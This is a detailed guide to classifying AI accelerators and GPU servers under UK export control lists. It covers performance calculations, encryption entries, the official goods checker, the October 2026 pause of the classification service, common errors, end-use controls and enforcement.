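| Eight-GPU board | 64-bit speed (TFLOPS) | APP at 0.3 | APP at 0.9 | 4A003.b | 4A507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 156 | 47 | 140 | Probably not | Probably not |
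| H100 or H200 | 540 | 162 | 486 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 296 | 89 | 266 | Yes | Yes |
| B300 | 10 | 3 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 265 | 80 | 239 | Yes | Yes |

The B300 is an exception. It is a newer AI chip than the B200, but its designers made it faster at 4-bit arithmetic at the expense of 64-bit and 8-bit integer work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Eight B300s reach 108,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits without sparsity, or 13,500 each. Each chip therefore has a TPP of 54,000, nine times the threshold in 3A501.a.16. An exporter who checked only the APP would wrongly conclude that the eight-chip server, one of the fastest AI servers on the market, needed no licence.

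Rubin's maker also quotes 1,600 TFLOPS for 64-bit matrix multiplication by emulation, in which software builds a precise result out of many less precise calculations. It is unclear whether this emulated speed counts towards APP. According to the American guide, the measure was meant to be independent of software, but the formula also relies on manufacturers' claims. Rubin exceeds 70 WT either way, but a future chip might exceed it only if emulated speed counts.

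### Boards, links and networks

Without further controls, a firm could avoid the limit on computers by shipping a fast one in pieces. Entry 4A003.c therefore covers electronic assemblies specially designed or modified to combine processors so that the total APP exceeds 70 WT. It covers assemblies below the limit only when they are shipped separately, not built into a computer. Suppose a maker designs a processor board with an APP of 20 WT for a system that takes up to four boards. The total is 80 WT, so the entry covers each board shipped separately. If the largest system in the product family takes only three, the total is 60 WT and the entry does not cover the boards.

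Entry 4A003.g covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of digital computers through external links, where each link carries more than 2.0 gigabytes per second in one direction. That is no longer fast, since 25-gigabit Ethernet carries about 3.1. Ordinary network equipment stays outside mainly because its designers did not make it specially for combining computers' performance. A Note also excludes:

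- internal connections such as backplanes and buses
- passive equipment, such as plain copper cable
- network access controllers, a term that includes many network cards
- communications channel controllers

(The Technical Notes that define the last two refer to "3A002.g.", apparently a mistake for 4A003.g.) The links between GPUs on one board are internal, however fast they are. A switch that joins GPUs in separate servers is much more likely to be listed. If a whole rack is sold as one computer, its maker can argue that even these switches are internal, but the Note does not define "internal".

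A computer that performs telecommunications or local-network functions must also be checked against Category 5 Part 1. Taken literally, that description covers most servers, but the first checks are quick. For example, 5A001.a covers equipment specially designed to withstand a nuclear electromagnetic pulse or to work below −55°C. A server acting as a router or a radio base station needs a fuller check.

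### Less common computers

Category 4 also controls several kinds of specialised computer and system. 4A001 covers computers hardened against radiation and computers rated to work below −45°C or above 85°C, although the temperature criterion has exemptions for civil cars, trains and aircraft. 4A005 covers systems for creating or controlling "intrusion software", which evades or defeats a computer's defences. 4A506 covers gate-based and measurement-based quantum computers with at least 34 working, connected qubits. It also sets an error limit, which loosens as the number of qubits grows and disappears at 2,000 qubits.

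4A004 includes 'neural computers', which it defines narrowly. Their hardware must be able to change the weights and number of connections between components based on earlier data. A server that runs neural networks on ordinary accelerators does not meet this definition. The definition applies only to 4A004, though it slightly supports the narrow reading of "neural network integrated circuits" in 3A001.a.9.

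### Encryption

Entry 5A002.a covers computers and their components if they use encryption to keep data confidential and the encryption is above a certain strength. The limits are low:

| Type of encryption | Covered if |
|---|---|
| Symmetric (one key locks and unlocks) | Key longer than 56 bits |
| RSA and similar | More than 512 bits |
| Elliptic curve | More than 112 bits |
| Post-quantum, such as Kyber | Any length |

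AES, the usual method for protecting disks and web traffic, uses keys of at least 128 bits, so practically every modern server exceeds the limits. Encryption used only for purposes such as authentication or digital signatures doesn't count. An encryption feature that arrives switched off doesn't count either, if it can be turned on only through a secure mechanism from the manufacturer, such as a licence key tied to that machine or customer.

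Most computers avoid control under 5A002 through one of two exemptions. The Cryptography Note exempts products that are on unrestricted sale to the public from stock, in shops or online. The user must be able to install the product without substantial help and must not be able to change the encryption easily. The product must also interest a wide range of people and businesses, and buyers must be able to learn its price and main functions without consulting the seller, except for a simple price enquiry. A laptop sold in a high-street shop clearly meets these conditions.

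Note 2.i exempts general-purpose computers and servers, including those never sold at retail, if their encryption uses only published or commercial standards. The encryption must also be part of a CPU that meets the Cryptography Note, part of an operating system that 5D002 (the entry for encryption software) does not cover, or limited to operating, administering or maintaining the equipment. An ordinary server with a standard processor and operating system usually qualifies, and so should the eight-A100 server if it has no other encryption.

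A server with eight H100s can encrypt data passing between the main processor and the accelerators so that the data-centre operator cannot read a customer's work. The method is a published standard, but part of the encryption is done in the accelerators. Note 2.i therefore appears not to apply, because an accelerator is not a CPU in the ordinary sense, its circuits are not part of the operating system, and protecting customers' data is more than maintenance. The rest of the server's encryption does fit the note.

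The Cryptography Note is unlikely to exempt the server from 5A002 either. Manufacturers usually sell such servers by negotiation, often with installation and support, and officials may consider the price, the typical customers and the technical skill required. A single accelerator card sold in an online shop at an advertised price is more likely to qualify. Another part of the Note covers components for products that already qualify, but not components that add new encryption. The eight-H100 server is therefore probably listed under 5A002.a.3 as well as 4A507 and 4A003.b, and its exporter should check that the licence also covers the encryption.

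NVIDIA's *Export Regulations* page lets exporters look up a product's American classification and whether it qualifies for the American exception for encryption products. These details can help identify products with encryption worth checking, but the exception does not exist in UK law.

### Software and technology for computers

Entry 4D001 covers software specially designed or modified for developing or producing listed computers, including those in 4A507. It does not cover software for running those computers, such as drivers and AI programming libraries, but any encryption in that software still needs checking against 5D002. Entry 4E001 covers technology, subject to the General Technology Note.

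Both entries cover software and technology for developing or producing digital computers with an APP above 24 WT, while the limit for the computers themselves is 70 WT. The eight-A100 server, at 47 WT, falls between the two limits. A British firm could probably sell the finished server abroad without a licence under 4A003, but would need one to email a factory in Taiwan the design files "required" for its speed.

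4E001 also covers technology for the "use" of computers in 4A507 and those above 70 WT, where "use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishment. The equivalent entry for chips, 3E001, covers only development and production. Instructions for running an advanced chip can therefore be controlled because the chip is inside a computer. The "and" in the definition of "use" leaves some doubt about whether a document must cover all six activities, so it is safer to assume that one is enough.

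The "required" test excludes much everyday information from control, but it is awkward to apply here because the only characteristic in 4A507 is that the computer contains a certain chip. The test surely excludes instructions for bolting a server into a rack, but control may well cover a confidential procedure for tuning the cooling and clock speeds so that eight accelerators can run at full power.

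The exemption for minimum installation and repair information helps when the server left the UK under a licence. A firm is more likely to need a licence for the information when the server was never in the UK. For example, if an engineer in Manchester sends unpublished repair procedures to a data centre in Singapore that bought its B300 servers in Taiwan, the servers have no UK export licence, so the engineer's firm may need one for the procedures.

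## Checking the answer, getting official advice and keeping a record

After working through the entries, an exporter can check the result with the official goods checker, an online search of the control lists. The ECJU also normally gives its own view through its Control List Classification (CLC) service, but in October 2026 it announced a temporary pause of that service. For now, most exporters will have to rely on their own reasoning and a good record of it.

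### The goods checker

The goods checker is part of SPIRE, the ECJU's online licensing system, though anyone can use it without an account. The user types a word, a phrase or a control code without its full stops, such as 3A001a7a. An advanced search takes up to three terms, and the user can choose to find entries containing any or all of them.

The tool shows the matching entries as a tree, in the order of the list. SPIRE's *Goods Checker Tool*, the official user guide, explains that the tree includes the headings above a match even if they are unrelated to the search. The tool highlights the search term in yellow, but not when the term is only in the body of an entry, so a relevant result can look irrelevant. An icon beside each entry opens the full text and the Notes.

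The tool only finds text. It does not take into account how fast a chip is or what encryption a server uses, so the user still has to read the thresholds and do the calculation.

A search with no matches is weak evidence that an item is uncontrolled. In SPIRE's *Goods Checker Example Searches*, a search for "AK47" finds nothing, although the rifle needs a licence, because the list describes weapons by type, not name. A search for "polonium" misses three controlled forms of the element because the entry describes them by the alpha particles they emit, so the user has to search for "alpha". The University of Manchester's *Determine whether you're working with controlled items* tells researchers to try as many alternative terms as possible.

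The same problem affects computers. The wording of the entries suggests how a search for a server with eight H100s should go:

1. "H100" is unlikely to help, because the entries describe chips by performance. "Server" is a poor term too, since the main computer entries refer to "computers" and "electronic assemblies".
2. "Computer" should find 4A003 and 4A507, among many irrelevant entries.
3. 4A507 depends on the chip, so the next search is for "integrated circuit" and "processing" together. The guide doesn't explain whether a word in a heading counts towards the entries below it, so it is worth repeating the search with "match any".
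4. "Cryptography" should lead to 5A002.
5. For software and technology, the user types 4D and 4E and browses the results.

The last step matters even if no hardware leaves the country. The University of Liverpool's *The Export Control List and End-Use Concerns* tells staff to find the code for the physical item first, even if they will not export it, and then look for the related technology.

It is unclear whether the tool includes the 500-series entries. Its landing page, the Export Control Organisation's *OGEL and Goods Checker Tools*, describes the dual-use part as Annex I, which has contained those entries since December 2025. But the page gives no date for the text being searched, and it still calls the regulation "retained", a label the law replaced with "assimilated" at the start of 2024. A user can check by entering 3A501a16 and 4A507. If neither appears, the tool is out of date for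 advanced chips. Even if both appear, their wording may predate the December 2026 amendments.

Exporters in Northern Ireland have to compare any result with the EU's Annex I, because the tool searches only the British version.

### The classification service

Exporters apply to the CLC service through SPIRE. The ECJU is replacing SPIRE with LITE (Licensing for International Trade and Enterprise), moving one service at a time. For example, Gail Leeson of Strong & Herd reported in April that applications for F680 approval, which firms need before they release classified defence material to foreigners, would finish moving by 31 July 2026 (Leeson (2026), in *Notice to Exporters*). The government's general guidance, *UK strategic export controls*, still lists the CLC service under SPIRE.

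The service is optional, so a firm that is confident of its classification can apply for a licence without using it. SPIRE's example searches include the warning that "this service is not a permission to export". The ECJU tells the firm whether an entry on the list describes the item and, if so, which one, but it doesn't approve a customer or a destination.

The answer can only be as good as the information that the exporter sends. For a chip, a useful request would include:

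- the datasheet for the exact model
- the dense speed at every bit length, with the TPP calculation
- the temperature and radiation ratings
- the number and speed of any serial links

For a server, it would also include the APP calculation, the connections between processors and a description of all the encryption. If a firm sends only the sparse speed of an L40S, the answer may well be that the chip is listed. If the firm leaves out the encryption in a server's accelerators, an answer that no entry applies will be useless for 5A002. The exporter remains legally responsible in both cases.

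The most detailed public terms are in *Notice to exporters 2018/15* (2018), which limited each enquiry to four items and barred firms from submitting several enquiries. The government has since withdrawn the notice as out of date, so the limit may no longer apply. The current general guidance gives no response time.

### The pause of October 2026

The ECJU published Notice to Exporters 2026/22, "temporary pause of the Control List Classification (CLC) Service", on 12 October 2026. An exporter with a question pending should read the notice for any exceptions and transitional arrangements.

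The pause probably continues, since the next three notices cover other matters: wider open general licences, the December amendments to the lists, and licences for encryption products. But the ECJU could have reopened the service without a numbered notice, so it is worth checking SPIRE before ruling the service out. General guidance pages that still recommend the service are weak evidence that it is running, because the government doesn't always update them when a service stops.

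The "temporary" suspension may also last a long time. The ECJU's predecessor suspended the same service in June 2014, and it did not return until 25 June 2018. *Control list classification service reinstated*, an article on the website of the Institute of Export and International Trade, attributed that suspension to staffing and resource pressures. The reason for the 2026 suspension may be different.

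The pause is awkwardly timed for chip exporters. It came seven weeks before new controls on advanced computing were due to take effect, and several of the doubtful cases, such as the L40S and small neural network chips, are the kind a firm would normally send to the service. The alternatives are less satisfactory. A firm can email or telephone the ECJU's general helpline, ask the manufacturer for its calculation, or pay a specialist lawyer or consultant. It can also apply for a licence for the particular export, and the ECJU can tell it if the item doesn't need one. Applying involves a lot of paperwork for a question about one chip, but it puts the question to the people who decide.

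The End User Advice Service, also in SPIRE, deals with concerns about a customer rather than the technical description of a product, so it is not a substitute for advice on classification.

### Common errors

Many wrong classifications are recognisable from the record alone, before anyone repeats the calculation.

The simplest error is to give a customs commodity code as the answer. Commodity codes determine duty and categorise goods for trade statistics. Processors and controllers share the code 8542 31 whether they run a washing machine or train an AI model, so the code can't show whether a chip exceeds a TPP of 6,000. If a product record has a commodity code but no control entry, nobody has classified the product for export control.

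American classification numbers are harder to spot because they have the same format as British codes. Some, such as 3A001, exist in both systems. Others are only American, including 3A090 for advanced chips and 5A992 for many mass-market encryption products. If either of these appears in a British record, it probably came straight from an American supplier. Using it can make an item look more or less controlled than it is in the UK. An A100 is in 3A090 but most likely outside the British entry, and a server marked 5A992 may still fall under 5A002 in the UK.

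A code beginning PL9013 or PL9014 shows that nobody has reclassified the product since 16 December 2025. Outdated checklists can be harder to spot. Strong & Herd's *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls* notes that exporters were used to seeing 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as the third character of a dual-use code. A spreadsheet or training guide written around those numbers will miss every entry with a 5.

Suppliers often say in one line that a product is "not controlled". This is of little use unless it names the country's list, the edition, the exact model and the figures behind the conclusion. It may have been correct for the United States, for the UK in 2024, or for a slower version of the card. The exporter should ask for the calculation and repeat it. If the supplier refuses to provide it, the exporter can usually work out the TPP from the public datasheet.

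The last error is to classify only the box, recording a single code or a single "no" for a product that needs several checks. The eight-B300 server is the clearest example. Its APP of 3 WT is far below the limit in 4A003.b, but its chips bring it under 4A507. For almost any server, a record is incomplete if it leaves out encryption or the files that engineers email to a factory. Temporary exports are also easy to forget. According to *Export controls*, the government's guide to dual-use items, a firm needs a licence to take controlled goods abroad for a trade show, a repair or use as a sample, even if they are coming back.

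Whether a product falls under the encryption entry now affects which licence a firm should request. Since 1 December 2026 the ECJU has issued no new cryptographic open individual licences, which let a named firm make repeated exports of encryption products. Military Technologies' *UK stops issuing cryptographic open export licences* (2026) reports that firms must instead apply for a military or dual-use open licence, depending on the items. Existing cryptographic licences remain valid. In future applications, firms will give a category of items instead of listing individual items, so a firm will probably need its own record of which products it believes the category includes.

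### When an unlisted item needs a licence

An item's export may still be restricted even if no entry applies to it. The UK has end-use controls, which depend on what the buyer will do with the item, and sanctions, which depend on the destination or the people involved.

The military end-use control in Article 12A of the Export Control Order 2008 can apply to an unlisted item that may be for military use in a destination under an arms embargo. It has covered China since 2022, which makes it important for computing equipment. Suppose a firm concludes that its eight-A100 server is outside every entry, then learns that the customer in China designs radar for the armed forces. The server's classification hasn't changed, but the firm should stop and contact the ECJU.

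The second control concerns weapons of mass destruction (WMD). An exporter needs permission to send an item if they suspect, or the government has told them, that it might be used in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The control also covers help and information, so it can apply to a repair, a training session, a video call or a conversation in person. It can also apply to some transfers of software or technology within the UK.

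Under *NTE 2023/21* (2023), an exporter who knows or suspects that items may be for WMD purposes has a legal duty to notify the ECJU. The duty applies whatever the End User Advice Service has told the exporter. Firms that export only to certain countries, such as Australia and Austria, don't need to use that service.

Sanctions can contain their own technical lists, with lower limits. For example, UK sanctions on Russia cover field programmable logic chips with between 200 and 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, too few for the dual-use list. They also cover 12-bit analogue-to-digital converters above 105 million samples per second, about a quarter of the dual-use limit. Some sanctions also identify goods by commodity code, so a product's code may determine whether they apply, even though it is no use for classifying the product under the control lists.

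Two bodies now license exports to sanctioned destinations. Since 27 April 2026, under *NTE 2026/12* (2026), the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation has dealt with sanctioned goods that are not on the export control lists. The ECJU deals with everything on the lists, including exports to sanctioned countries. Both still take applications through SPIRE. An item that falls under both sets of rules needs only one application, which officials assess against both.

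### What to put in the record

A classification record should let another engineer reach the same answer without asking the person who wrote it. That means keeping the figures and their sources, the entries that the exporter rejected as well as any that applied, and the points where the text was unclear. For the eight-A100 server, if its main processors are two EPYC 7742s and it has no unusual encryption, the core of the record might look like this:

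| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| What is the product? | Exact server model, A100 version, main processors, operating system and network cards, with datasheets attached |
| Which law? | Assimilated Annex I for Great Britain, with the date of the version used |
| Advanced chips (4A507)? | Probably not. TPP is 4,992 per chip from the dense 16-bit speed. The list's 300-TFLOPS example appears to be wrong |
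| Arithmetic speed (4A003.b)? | Probably not. About 49 WT with a weight of 0.3 for the A100s. Manufacturer's reply on the weight attached |
| Encryption (5A002)? | No. Note 2.i applies, because the encryption is standard and part of the CPU and operating system |
| Software and technology? | Design files need a separate check, because the limit for them is 24 WT |
| Who decided, and when? | Name, date and anyone consulted |
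| What would reopen it? | A change in the list, a different accelerator, new encryption or a firmware upgrade that raises the speed |

The "probably" in two of the rows should stay. Recording a doubtful reading as a plain "no" will mislead the next person who uses the record and make it less convincing if an inspector asks how the firm dealt with the doubt. Any advice from the ECJU belongs in the file with the request, since the reply means little without the information officials based it on.

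Checks on the customer, the end use and sanctions should go with each order, because they can change while the product stays the same.

The list is updated about twice a year, according to the government's page *Consolidated list of strategic military and dual-use items that require export authorisation* (2013), and exporters are responsible for noticing the changes. A firm can subscribe to the ECJU's notices by email and review the affected products whenever one announces a change. The University of Cambridge's *Export Control Classification Guidance* asks researchers to consider reclassifying a project if the project itself changes significantly. A chip designer could do the same when a project moves to a gate-all-around process.

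### Enforcement

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax and customs authority, enforces the controls. Officials can seize goods and revoke licences, and the maximum prison sentence is 10 years. HMRC can also offer a compound settlement, in which an exporter pays to avoid prosecution.

The ECJU published at least four notices about compound settlements in 2025 (2025/05, 2025/08, 2025/18 and 2025/31). Notice 2026/03 announced that a company director had been jailed for an illegal export. None of the five titles mentions misclassification. Settlement announcements have traditionally been short and have not named the exporter, so they are a poor guide to how often breaches begin with a wrong code rather than a missing licence or deliberate evasion.

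A firm that discovers it has breached export controls should report it to HMRC as soon as possible. For example, a computer shop might find that it has been sending gaming PCs with RTX 5090 cards to Singapore without a licence since June 2025, because its classification still relied on the transfer-rate condition that the government had removed in May. Its report must give the dates and details of the exports, with invoices and other documents. It must also explain how the shop found the breach, why it happened and what the shop has done to prevent another. If an ECJU inspector found the breach during an audit, the inspector will already have told HMRC, but the government still strongly advises the firm to make its own report.
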